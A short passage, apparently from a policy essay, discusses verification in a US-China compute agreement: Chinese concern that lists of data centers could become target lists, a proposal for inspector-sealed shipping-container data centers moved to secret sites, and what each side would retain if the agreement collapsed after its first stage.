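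China worries that a list of its data centers could serve as a list of targets, and addressing that worry may require a slower timetable. Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centers built into shipping containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the owner moved them to a secret location. Inspectors would then have to rely on seals and sensors that they could no longer visit freely. No one has shown that such equipment can withstand tampering by a determined government, so Washington would have good reason to allow this only for a small share of the fleet.

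If the paired agreement collapsed after its first stage, both sides would keep what they had learned. Beijing would have details of large American clusters, many of which already appear on public maps, while Washington would have an accurate count of Huawei's new chips, which outside analysts have so far only estimated.
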